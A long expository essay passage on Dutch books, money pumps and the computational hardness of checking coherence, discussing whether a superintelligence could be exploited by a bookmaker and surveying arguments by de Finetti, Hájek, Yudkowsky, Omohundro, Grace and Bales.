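# Could a superintelligence be Dutch-booked? Computational limits, hidden schemes and approximate coherence

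## Dutch books, money pumps and computational hardness

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent, whether a person or a machine, would accept individually given its credences, but that together lose it money whatever happens. The agent's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to it, treated here as the price at which the agent will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. Since the 1920s, philosophers have used Dutch books and the closely related money pump to argue that a rational agent's beliefs and preferences must be consistent in certain exact ways.

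No known method can check in reasonable time, in every case, whether a large set of logically connected beliefs is consistent, and faster hardware barely helps. So a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far outperforms the best human experts at practically every intellectual task but still runs on finite hardware, would probably have some inconsistencies it had never noticed. Could a bookmaker (whoever offers the bets and tries to profit from the inconsistencies) assemble trades too long or intricate for the machine to follow, and so be certain to take its money?

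### Losing for certain

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and credence 0.7 that the same toss will land tails. A bookmaker sells it a bet that pays 1 on heads for 0.60 and a bet that pays 1 on tails for 0.70. The agent considers both prices fair and pays 1.30 in total. Exactly one bet pays out, so the agent gets 1 back and loses 0.30 however the coin lands.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
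|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Bet on tails, bought for 0.70 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Total | −0.30 | −0.30 |

If the two credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would instead have bought both bets from the agent for 0.90 and collected 1. The agent's loss grows in proportion to the stakes.

The bookmaker needs no private information about the coin. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt, 1993) describes a bettor who knows the agent's advertised odds and nothing about the world that the agent does not know. The bettor profits by selling the agent something at a high price and buying it back at a low one. In the coin example, buying a bet on tails for 0.70 leaves the agent exactly where it would be after selling a bet on heads for 0.30, so in effect it has bought heads at 0.60 and sold heads at 0.30.

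Preferences can fail in a similar way. A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to an earlier position with less of something it values. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the standard case, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it starts with C and will pay 1 for any trade to an option it prefers. It pays 1 to swap C for B, 1 to swap B for A, and 1 to swap A for C. It now holds C again and is 3 poorer, and nothing in its preferences prevents another round.

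### De Finetti's theorem and Ramsey's remark

In *La prévision* (1937), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called credences "coherent" if no Dutch book can be made against them. By the theorem usually credited to him, an agent's credences are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability: no credence falls below 0, every logical truth has credence 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences.

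Each violation allows a different Dutch book. An agent with a negative credence in a claim will pay someone to take a bet on it, and will lose more if the bet pays out. An agent with credence 0.9 in a logical truth will sell, for 0.90, a bet that is certain to pay 1. An agent that gives 0.2 to one claim, 0.3 to an incompatible claim, and 0.6 to "one or the other" will sell the two separate bets for 0.50 in total and buy the combined bet for 0.60. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the agent loses 0.10.

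The other half of the theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, is that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. Hájek thinks writers neglect this half, but the argument for coherence needs it, because a sure loss counts against incoherent agents only if coherent agents can avoid it. He makes the comparison with death. Everyone who violates the laws of probability will eventually die, but that is no reason to obey them, because everyone who obeys them will die too.

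The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached the idea earlier, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He mentioned only in passing that an agent who broke the laws "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". His main complaint was that such an agent's choices would depend on how someone presented the options. In the coin example, the agent can judge the bet on heads for 0.60 to be fair or bad depending on how it counts the price. If it counts the price separately, it expects 0.6 × 1 back and pays 0.60, for a net value of zero. If it counts net results, it has credence 0.6 in winning 0.40 and credence 0.7 in losing 0.60, for an expected value of 0.24 − 0.42 = −0.18.

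This also exposes an assumption in the standard argument. Its usual rule for valuing a bet on heads sets the credence in tails at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, whatever the agent thinks about tails, which makes the bet fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Brian Hedden pointed out in 2013 that this rule assumes a significant part of the consistency that the argument is meant to establish. An incoherent machine that calculated in the second way would turn down the bookmaker's first offer. So whether inconsistent credences lead to bad trades depends on how the agent turns credences into decisions.

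The standard procedure is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every outcome a number, its utility. For each available act, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the highest total. A 0.6 chance of something worth 100 has an expected utility of 60, so the agent prefers it to a certain 50. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) lists the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on preferences: completeness (the agent can compare any two prospects), transitivity (no cycles), continuity (no infinitely large jumps in value) and independence (roughly, mixing the same third prospect into two others does not change which of them the agent prefers). The money-pump victim violates transitivity, so no assignment of utilities fits its preferences, because A's utility would have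 to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Utility matters to Dutch book arguments because money is a poor measure of value. Someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might happily risk 2 on either of two bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Yet the proof for sums of credences assumes that bets acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. Stating the payoffs in utility removes some of this problem, but it requires assuming that utilities add.

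The clause about logical truths is a stronger idealisation. To give every logical truth credence 1, an agent has to recognise all of them, however long. This requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. Hájek says explicitly that the argument's standard of rationality suits logically omniscient agents, not humans. A person who has not heard that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem may reasonably give it credence 0.9, and will then sell for 0.90 a bet that is certain to pay 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and doubts that such a person is less rational than someone who avoids the Dutch book by refusing to hold any opinion. A superintelligence would also fail to recognise some logical truths, though they would be harder than Fermat's Last Theorem.

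### Bets at one time and trades over time

The coin bets exploit prices that the agent holds simultaneously. The agent might change its mind in the few moments it takes to place them, but Armendt finds this objection weak because beliefs ordinarily last from one moment to the next. Other schemes, called Dutch strategies, depend on a change of mind. The best known is David Lewis's, which works against an agent that plans to revise its credences by some rule other than conditionalisation, the standard one. Under conditionalisation, an agent that learns some fact adopts whatever credence it previously had on the supposition of that fact.

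Here is Lewis's strategy with numbers. An agent gives 0.5 to a test on a machine coming back positive, and 0.8 to the machine being faulty if the test is positive. Its revision rule, however, will take it only to 0.6 when a positive result arrives. The bookmaker sells it three bets beforehand, each fair by its lights:

- for 0.40, a bet paying 1 if the test is positive and the machine is faulty;
- for 0.40, a bet paying 0.80 if the test is negative;
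- for 0.10, a bet paying 0.20 if the test is positive.

The agent has paid 0.90. If the test is negative, it gets back 0.80. If the test is positive, it gets 0.20, and the first bet becomes a plain bet on the fault. The bookmaker then buys that bet back at the agent's new price of 0.60, which brings the agent's total to 0.80 again. The agent loses 0.10 either way.

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has to know the agent's revision rule before the test result comes in, and that the agent has to stick to the rule. With the coin, the bookmaker needs only today's prices. Losing to a Dutch strategy is also less clearly a sign that something is wrong with the agent. William Talbott describes a woman who is nearly certain that she ate spaghetti last night and who knows that in a year, having forgotten, she will put the chance at 0.1. She would buy a bet on the spaghetti at 0.99 today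 and sell it at 0.10 next year. Miller concludes that all humans are open to Dutch strategies of this sort. A machine with perfect records might not be, though it would still need to foresee where a long sequence of trades would lead.

### What makes a problem hard

Satisfiability illustrates what it means for a problem to be too hard to compute. It is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the basic claims makes every statement on a list true. For example, take three statements: Ann or Bob is in the building; if Ann is in, the light is on; and if Bob is in, the light is on. All three are true if Ann is in, Bob is out and the light is on. If we add a fourth statement, that the light is off, then Ann and Bob must both be out. That contradicts the first statement, so no assignment makes all four true.

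Three basic claims have eight possible assignments of true and false. A hundred claims have about 10^30, and a computer checking a trillion every second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle about ten more claims in the same time.

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because an assignment such as "Ann in, Bob out, light on" is such a proof. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. "Do these statements contradict one another?" is in coNP because one assignment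 that makes them all true proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows a form of proof that stays short for every set of contradictory statements.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ. If they do, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

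Suppose an agent is certain of the first three statements but gives only 0.9 credence to the light being on. The bookmaker sells it a bet on each of the three statements for 1 and buys from it a bet on the light for 0.90, where each bet pays 1 if its claim is true. If all three statements are true, the agent gets back the 3 it paid, but the light must be on, so it pays out 1 after receiving only 0.90. If any of the three is false, the agent loses at least 1 on that bet, and the 0.90 does not cover the loss. Either way, it loses at least 0.10. The bookmaker can guarantee this because the three statements together contradict "the light is off". With three thousand statements, the agent might never find the contradiction, and checking whether a list of credences over compound claims is coherent is NP-hard.

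NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though. As *10 quick takes about AGI* explains, if P and NP differ, it rules out a fast deterministic algorithm that solves every instance of the problem, even for a superintelligence. Particular instances may still be easy. In the building example, the darkness determines everything else, so nobody needs to try all eight assignments. Formulas used to check chip designs often have enough of this kind of structure for existing programs to settle them, even with hundreds of thousands of basic claims. Even if a superintelligence is almost certainly incoherent somewhere, it could therefore still handle every set of bets it met in ordinary commerce. The limit is stricter in languages richer than simple true-or-false combinations, where no algorithm, however slow, can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth.

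### From an inconsistency to a loss

A bookmaker profits from an agent's incoherence only if an inconsistency exists, someone can find it, the agent accepts the trades that exploit it, and the agent loses enough to make those trades worthwhile for the bookmaker.

The easiest claim to accept is that a Dutch book exists against a machine that lacks logical omniscience, but people might be unable to see any of the inconsistencies left in a machine much more capable than they are.

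Finding the inconsistency is harder, because the bookmaker also has finite computing power. Hájek observes that a bumbling idiot could sell an agent a Dutch book by accident, but a bookmaker cannot rely on such accidents for profit. Reversing every trade in a Dutch book produces what Hájek calls a Czech book, which guarantees the incoherent agent a profit. A bookmaker who trades without knowing where the inconsistency lies has no more reason to expect a Dutch book than a Czech book. In a 1979 paper, Kennedy and Chihara made the related point that even agents who are forced to bet may not be exploited for their incoherent prices if making the book would require knowing some very complicated logical truth. A bookmaker who builds the puzzle around an answer they already know has better prospects.

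A Dutch book also requires the agent to accept the bets. The agent can decline every offer, or decline whenever a stranger proposes an oddly specific package of bets, and this simple defence seriously weakens any literal reading of the Dutch book argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the situations in which this defence fails. In forced betting, the agent has to post prices, and an opponent chooses the stakes and direction of each bet. If the opponent also wants to maximise profit and plays perfectly, incoherent prices are ruinous. Most agents are not in this position most of the time, though a machine that ran a trading desk and quoted prices all day would come fairly close.

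Theorists usually let the bookmaker choose stakes as large as needed, partly, as Armendt remarks, to turn tiny violations into significant losses. Real counterparties can't stake unlimited amounts. If the bookmaker can guarantee a profit of only 0.0001 per unit staked, a total stake of a million earns 100, from which the bookmaker must pay for the search that found the incoherence. The largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake is called the arbitrage profit, and it can be used to measure degrees of incoherence.

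Degrees are necessary because there are two standards of coherence. An agent is ideally coherent if all its credences exactly match one probability distribution and, where preferences matter, its choices exactly match expected utility. Approximable coherence is the degree or kind of coherence that an agent can reach with a stated amount of computation. De Finetti's theorem implies that a Dutch book exists against any agent that falls short of the ideal, but it doesn't establish how long the book is, how much computation it takes to find or how much it yields. One can also doubt whether a standard that no machine can meet should count as a standard of rationality. Lingamneni (2013), in *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, raises a similar doubt about credences given as ranges instead of single numbers. He argues that some ways of valuing bets with such credences can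 be rational but are in general intractable to compute, which makes them hard to use in a definition of rationality.

Incoherence is also a different fault from inaccuracy. Suppose a dogmatist gives 0.99 to heads and 0.01 to tails on every toss of a fair coin. These credences add up to 1 and no Dutch book exists, since a bookmaker who sells the dogmatist a bet on heads for 0.99 will lose 0.01 whenever heads comes up. But heads comes up only half the time, so the dogmatist loses 0.49 per bet on average. A second agent gives 0.50 to heads and 0.51 to tails. It is incoherent, and a bookmaker can take 0.01 from it on each toss without risk by selling it both bets. The coherent agent still loses money much faster. Hájek gives a more extreme example, in which a sure loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

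## Why a superintelligence might leave no inconsistency that people could exploit

A machine could have many inconsistencies and still never lose money to a human bookmaker, as long as no human could find them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence would be in roughly this position, building on earlier work by Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher.

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that machines able to improve their own design will converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) described this as a drive, meaning a tendency that will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In his account, such machines will represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. His reason, given in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The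 Basic AI Drives* (2009), is that an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to exploitation, which he defines as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values.

An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose time and money even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction written for Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, uses an example from Omohundro. Someone with circular preferences between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. At 50 dollars a ride, each circuit costs 150 dollars, even though none of the drivers planned to exploit the passenger.

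Yudkowsky turned this into a claim about what people can predict. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. An incoherent agent will in some situations follow a dominated strategy, a course of action to which some available alternative is certainly better by the agent's own lights.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes dominated strategies that are cheap to detect and avoid.
3. A person can predict a specific, costly incoherence in a superintelligence only if finding it takes little computation by the superintelligence's standards.
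4. Therefore, if strong and general optimisation has shaped a superintelligence, people will not be able to predict a specific, costly incoherence in it.

### From incoherence to waste

A series of trades illustrates the first premise. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so if she likes apples at all, she would have done better not to trade. She lost apples because she priced oranges inconsistently, buying two at 4 apples each and selling one for 2 and another for 3.

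Inconsistent prices also waste things that nobody trades, such as lives. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he refuses to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three people but spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save one, he could have saved more people with the same money. He doesn't have to believe that a life has a price in dollars, but if no single price per life fits all his choices, then he could save more people without spending more, apart from complications about options too large for his budget.

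The Allais paradox, an old finding from experiments on human choice, is a less obvious case. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of 5 million, but most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of 5 million to a 50 per cent chance of 1 million. No utilities fit both choices. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that the utility of 1 million is more than 0.9 times that of 5 million, and the second implies that it is less.

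Yudkowsky shows how this pattern makes an agent lose money. A switch determines whether the agent will play for the certain million or for the 90 per cent chance of 5 million, and the agent plays only if a coin lands tails. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, that setting gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of 1 million, so it pays a penny to flip the switch and get a 45 per cent chance of 5 million instead. If the coin lands tails, the agent now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to flip the switch back. If the coin lands heads, it doesn't play and has lost the first penny. In both cases, it would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

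These examples are illustrations, not proofs, as Arbital acknowledges. One formal result is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. Roughly, the theorem is that any rule for acting on observations either matches what an agent would do by updating some initial set of probabilities, or is strictly dominated by a rule that does.

To support the second premise, Yudkowsky describes several ways optimisation would remove this kind of waste. The agent might notice that it has spent 150 dollars on taxi rides that took it back to where it started, and change its habits. Its programmers might notice first and correct the behaviour to avoid paying for the taxis. Training that rewards good results would also penalise the circular trips. Each loss is a reason to fix the behaviour that caused it, even for someone who doesn't care about coherence itself.

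### Circles that nobody can see

Yudkowsky concedes in the Arbital introduction that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, because there are too many possibilities to consider. But he argues that if a superintelligence goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, people will not see the circles either.

His main example of an incoherence that could survive involves a theorem and a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove it. The probability that two claims are both true can never exceed the probability that one of them is. Suppose someone asks a machine how likely the theorem is, and it answers 0.30. They then ask how likely it is that the theorem and the lemma are both true. The mention of the lemma hints at a promising way to prove the theorem, so the machine answers 0.45, although it has received no new evidence from outside.

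A bookmaker who foresaw this could buy a bet on the theorem from the machine for 0.30, mention the lemma, and then sell the machine a bet on both claims for 0.45. Each bet pays 1 if it wins. The machine's results would be:

| | Theorem and lemma true | Only theorem true | Theorem false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on theorem, sold for 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Bet on both, bought for 0.45 | +0.55 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
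| Total | −0.15 | −1.15 | −0.15 |

The machine loses at least 0.15, yet its credences may be coherent at every moment. Once it has heard about the lemma, it might coherently give the theorem 0.50 and both claims 0.45. The bookmaker therefore has to make the first trade before giving the hint, knowing that the hint will raise the machine's credence in both claims. If that credence were 0.20 instead, the bookmaker would hold a bet on the theorem and have no guaranteed profit.

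The machine can also defend itself without finding the inconsistency. A stranger who is keen to buy bets on the theorem at 0.30 may know something the machine doesn't, and the machine should take that into account before it sells. Arbital calls the underlying problem adversarial selection and gives it as a reason not to offer to buy and sell bets at the same price in real life.

Yudkowsky suggests two versions of his thesis that could survive such cases. The first is that advanced agents would appear to people to strictly obey some standard of approximable coherence, which would include a way to assign credences to unproved mathematical claims. He finds this plausible but admits that not knowing what the standard would be is a large gap. The second is the conclusion in step 4, that the machine is able to remove any violation simple enough for people to predict and has a reason to remove any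 violation large enough for people to care about. He thinks any practical conclusions should be based on this second version.

The second version rules out only the advance knowledge that a bookmaker would need to plan a profitable scheme. People could still know that a superintelligence is incoherent somewhere, and they could recognise a particular inconsistency after the fact.

Yudkowsky lists several loopholes even in this version. An inconsistency that does the agent no harm might remain visible, but a bookmaker could not use it to make the agent worse off. More seriously, some process might be strong enough to produce a powerful agent and still reliably miss one kind of incoherence. The agent would have to tolerate the same fault, or it would repair itself. Someone might also build a machine that is powerful but not highly optimised, by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of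 computing power and preventing the machine from modifying itself or building other agents. Finally, some unusual designs might escape the argument, or some way of making decisions might be better than probability theory and expected utility but look incoherent by their standards.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be what Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls efficient. An agent is efficient relative to an observer if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. This means that the observer cannot tell in which direction the agent's estimates will be wrong, or think of a strategy that would serve the agent's preferences better than the one it chooses.

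Efficient agents can still be wrong. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but a person should not expect to predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. Any reasoning behind that prediction would also be available to the machine, which could then correct the estimate.

The main analogy is with the short-term prices of heavily traded shares. These prices are sometimes badly wrong and then correct sharply, but people can't reliably predict 10 per cent changes in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead. If a simple scheme for selling options earns steady money, it will probably lose everything it has made occasionally. The analogy covers only beliefs, because market prices don't choose between strategies. For actions, the article uses chess. When a chess program makes a move that looks strange to an ordinary player, the player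 should conclude that the move is better than it looks. The article doesn't extend this comparison to grandmasters who have hours to think.

The limit matters because the same program can be efficient relative to a beginner and inefficient relative to a stronger program that can detect its mistakes. Similarly, a superintelligence could be safe from every human bookmaker and still lose to another superintelligence. Step 3 relies on a large difference in ability, where a search that takes a person years is trivial for the machine. Between equals, the bookmaker can use all its computing power on a small part of the agent's beliefs, while the agent has to divide its own among everything it does. A person who searches with a powerful machine also counts as a more capable observer than a person working alone.

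A comment below the article tries to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It assumes that the machine never knowingly keeps a bias, and that it is better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its estimates. If a human could predict one of these errors, the machine could too, and would already have corrected it. The second assumption is doubtful, because even without more computing power, a person with secret knowledge may be able to predict errors that the machine cannot.

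One objection, in another comment, is that efficiency relative to all of humanity means being smarter than people in every way, whereas most discussions concern machines that are smarter in some ways. This matters for Dutch books because a bookmaker needs only one area in which the machine is weak. For instance, people have beaten Go programs that were far stronger than any human in ordinary play. A respondent in the same thread agrees that efficiency is a very strong assumption, often stronger than the conclusion requires, but considers it extremely plausible given enough cognitive power.

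### Did the agent lose anything?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a problem for the first premise. He pointed out that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the action the agent would in fact take after each possible history, and 0 to every other action. By this measure, even a robot that twitches at random always does as well as possible.

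The same move can explain away a money pump. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny for each of three swaps, from an apple to a banana, then to a carrot, then back to an apple. Perhaps it wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and paid three pennies to get what it wanted. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the more familiar example of a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not pumped money out of this customer.

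Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, looked for a definition of coherence that would avoid the problem. If preferences concern only the state of the world at a single moment, paying to travel in a circle is incoherent. But this definition excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years, because there may be no moment at which the world contains a record of whether the goal was met. If preferences concern whole histories, that goal is allowed, but so is any sequence of actions. Even under the first definition, a traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and remember the journey. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of behaviour in the real world.

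In reply, Wei Dai proposed counting two histories as different outcomes only if some process that shapes agents would be likely to distinguish between them. No such process distinguishes one random pattern of a robot's twitches from another, so no utility function over these outcomes could single out the pattern the robot happened to follow. Grace points out that coherence can make some behaviour much more likely without ruling any out. She adds that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs as well as on what it does.

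Grace gives the example of an automated assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then accepts an upgrade to 7 dollars a week that adds morning classes, and finally takes a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has wasted money by its own standards and has a reason to change. An assistant that liked this exact sequence of deals would behave the same way but have no such reason. Grace compares the two cases to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, and the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second is likely to drive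 off once the couple settles the argument.

Yudkowsky replies that training which scores later results will penalize strategies that go in circles, so it will not produce agents that value particular histories of pointless trades. Critics answer that he is assuming training will make the agent care about outcomes, and that no coherence theorem establishes this. One critic imagines a pretend stock market in a school where the pupils care only about making prices match their favourite numbers, so the market is full of easy arbitrage. Another participant in the discussion objects that these pupils would soon run out of money and that more coherent traders would then dominate the market.

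Redescription matters less for the Dutch book question than for predictions about what an AI will want. The agent in the fruit example may have enjoyed every swap, but it still lost three pennies to the bookmaker, and its owner would probably object to the loss. A bookmaker can keep taking money from such an agent whether or not anyone calls it coherent. Redescription affects only whether the agent has made a mistake by its own standards.

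A separate difficulty is that some kinds of incoherence have no known money pump. Bales finds that nobody has constructed one for violations of continuity, the condition that rules out infinitely large jumps in value. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent chance or any smaller one. The agent isn't certain to lose by doing this, though it may look foolish, because it does reduce the risk. It also isn't clear that an enemy could profit. If a stranger promised the agent infinite value for 100 pounds, the agent would consider whether the stranger was lying and whether it could pursue infinite value better by spending the money elsewhere. Elliott Thornley disputes the corresponding argument about incomplete preferences, though Bales suspects that it succeeds for predicting an AI's behaviour.

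### Whether training removes what nobody exploits

Bales also disputes the strong form of the second premise, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether. He accepts that human designers, competition between systems and the use of AI to improve AI would make such machines more competent. But he doubts that this would make them fully coherent, because he thinks full coherence has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it appears to.

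A machine gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. To profit, a bookmaker has to know the machine's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to carry out the trades. If the inconsistency concerns a rare mineral, for example, the bookmaker needs access to the mineral. Most of the ways people take advantage of one another don't depend on incoherence. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than others, and states threaten force. An enemy who could not build a Dutch book could still use these methods against a perfectly coherent machine.

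Coherence also takes effort that might protect the machine's money better if it went elsewhere, for example into learning more about financial markets. Another drawback arises when one AI designs its successor. Suppose the first machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and makes its successor consistent by giving it a preference for A over C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though the first machine prefers C.

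Computation is also a constraint. Researchers including Iris van Rooij have argued that maximising expected utility is intractable if the agent's picture of the world is fine-grained enough. They also argue that behaving as if one maximised it must be intractable, since an agent that always behaved this way would have solved the same problem. Bales thinks rejecting the whole argument for this reason would be an overreaction. A machine could use a coarser picture of the world or a tractable method that comes close to the ideal, though even close approximations take computation.

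He takes company boards, many of which decide by majority vote, as some evidence that incoherence can survive competition. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, yet the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Companies in fiercely competitive markets still vote this way, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles much or because the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

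Companies may be a poor guide to superintelligence, however. The Arbital article on efficiency argues that they are not efficient even relative to ordinary people. A company's share price often rises as soon as the company dismisses a chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. Such mistakes last because outsiders cannot profit by correcting them. If this is right, companies are not evidence that visible incoherence survives strong optimisation. They do still support Bales's narrower point that people can know about a fault for a long time without anyone fixing it.

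Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits, so we should not expect advanced AI to achieve it. But he thinks the threat of exploitation is likely to make AI behave more coherently, especially in situations that it often meets or where the threat is serious. Since AI will operate among humans, it could become immune to the schemes that humans are able to carry out. Bales cites Yudkowsky, who makes a similar claim.

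The remaining disagreement is about new schemes. Optimisation responds to losses, so it doesn't target an inconsistency that never caused one during training. If a bookmaker later offers a scheme nobody has tried, the machine has to protect itself by reasoning about the offer. According to step 3, it could do any calculation that a human bookmaker had done, and with less effort. But it has to decide to do that calculation, and do it before accepting the first trade, when the rest of the scheme may not yet be visible.

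### Pressure towards coherence

Grace says coherence arguments point to incentives for agents to become coherent. An incoherent agent has a reason to reform itself, the people or processes that produce agents face pressure to make them more coherent, and coherent agents have some competitive advantage over incoherent ones. She expects reform to leave an agent much as it was but less conflicted. For example, an agent that was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of around twelve, rather than come to want an elaborate sequence of trades.

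Whether such incentives change anything depends on the agent. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself without outside help. It must be able to detect the incoherence, face a realistic chance of loss large enough to deserve its attention, respond to that chance by becoming more coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent might not meet the third condition, because after paying for a series of trades that left it where it started, it could reason that every trade was good and so losing the money was good too.

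A well-hidden inconsistency fails the first condition, and one that nobody is likely to exploit fails the second. AI Impacts notes that a fault could be hard to detect when it is a logical relationship between all of an agent's preferences. In either case, a machine could remain incoherent even if it were able and willing to correct every fault it noticed.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and AI Impacts concedes that it may often be too weak to matter. Grace observes that after hundreds of thousands of years, humans are still not coherent and still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. She is cautious about applying this to machines because computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution a very long time, and because the strength of the pressure depends on how easily an agent can change itself.

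Greater intelligence might also create new inconsistencies. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work on the finding that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory. An agent that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent, and inconsistencies among them are harder to recognise. Bales does not treat this as decisive, but it weakens the assumption that more optimisation always makes an agent more coherent.

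## Why checking for a Dutch book is computationally hard

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any single probability distribution matches an agent's credences in a list of claims built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not". By de Finetti's theorem, a Dutch book exists exactly when no such distribution does. Computer scientists know fairly precisely how hard this problem is. George Boole posed it in 1854. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), other writers rediscovered it several times before Nils Nilsson brought it to the attention of AI researchers in 1986.

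Nilsson asked whether an agent that gives 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B can coherently give 0.6 to "A or B". It can't, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. A bookmaker can sell the agent a bet on A for 0.80 and buy from it a bet on "A or B" for 0.60, and the agent will lose at least 0.20.

With more claims, such mistakes are harder to see. A world is one way of marking every basic claim true or false, so n basic claims allow 2^n worlds. A probability distribution gives each world a probability, and the probability of a compound claim is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether any distribution matches a given list of credences is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is both NP-hard and in NP. The hardness follows from the case where every credence is 1. An agent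 that is certain of every claim on a list is coherent only if the claims are all true in some world, so a method that could check any list of credences could also decide whether such a world exists, which is the satisfiability problem.

The problem stays hard even if each claim on the list mentions at most two basic claims, although ordinary satisfiability is then easy. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved this with a network-colouring puzzle, which has the same structure as exam timetabling. Suppose a school must fit its exams into three days, and two exams clash if some pupil takes both. An agent gives credence 1/3 to each exam being on each day, and is certain that no exam is on two days and that clashing exams are on different days. If a workable timetable exists, moving every exam one or two days later, with the last day wrapping round to the first, gives two more. Assigning probability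 1/3 to each of the three timetables reproduces the agent's credences, so they are coherent. If no workable timetable exists, no probability distribution fits the credences and the agent is open to a Dutch book.

A small example has four exams that all clash with one another. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet on each exam being on Monday, for 4/3 in total. For each of the six pairs of exams, it also sells the agent a bet, at a price of 1, that the two will not both be on Monday. If one exam is on Monday, the agent wins one of the first four bets and all six of the others, and loses 1/3 overall. If a second exam is also on Monday, the agent wins one more of the first four bets but loses one of the six, so its overall loss is the same. Further exams on Monday increase the loss. In a large timetable, the conflict may involve hundreds of exams even though any small group of them is easy to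 schedule, so the agent's credences look sensible both individually and in small groups.

### Sure wins from simple bets

Lingamneni proves a similar result for bets that are individually easy to judge. A dealer (the agent, in the terms used so far) sells bets at fixed prices and never buys any. A customer (the bookmaker) wants to know whether some selection of the bets makes a profit in every world.

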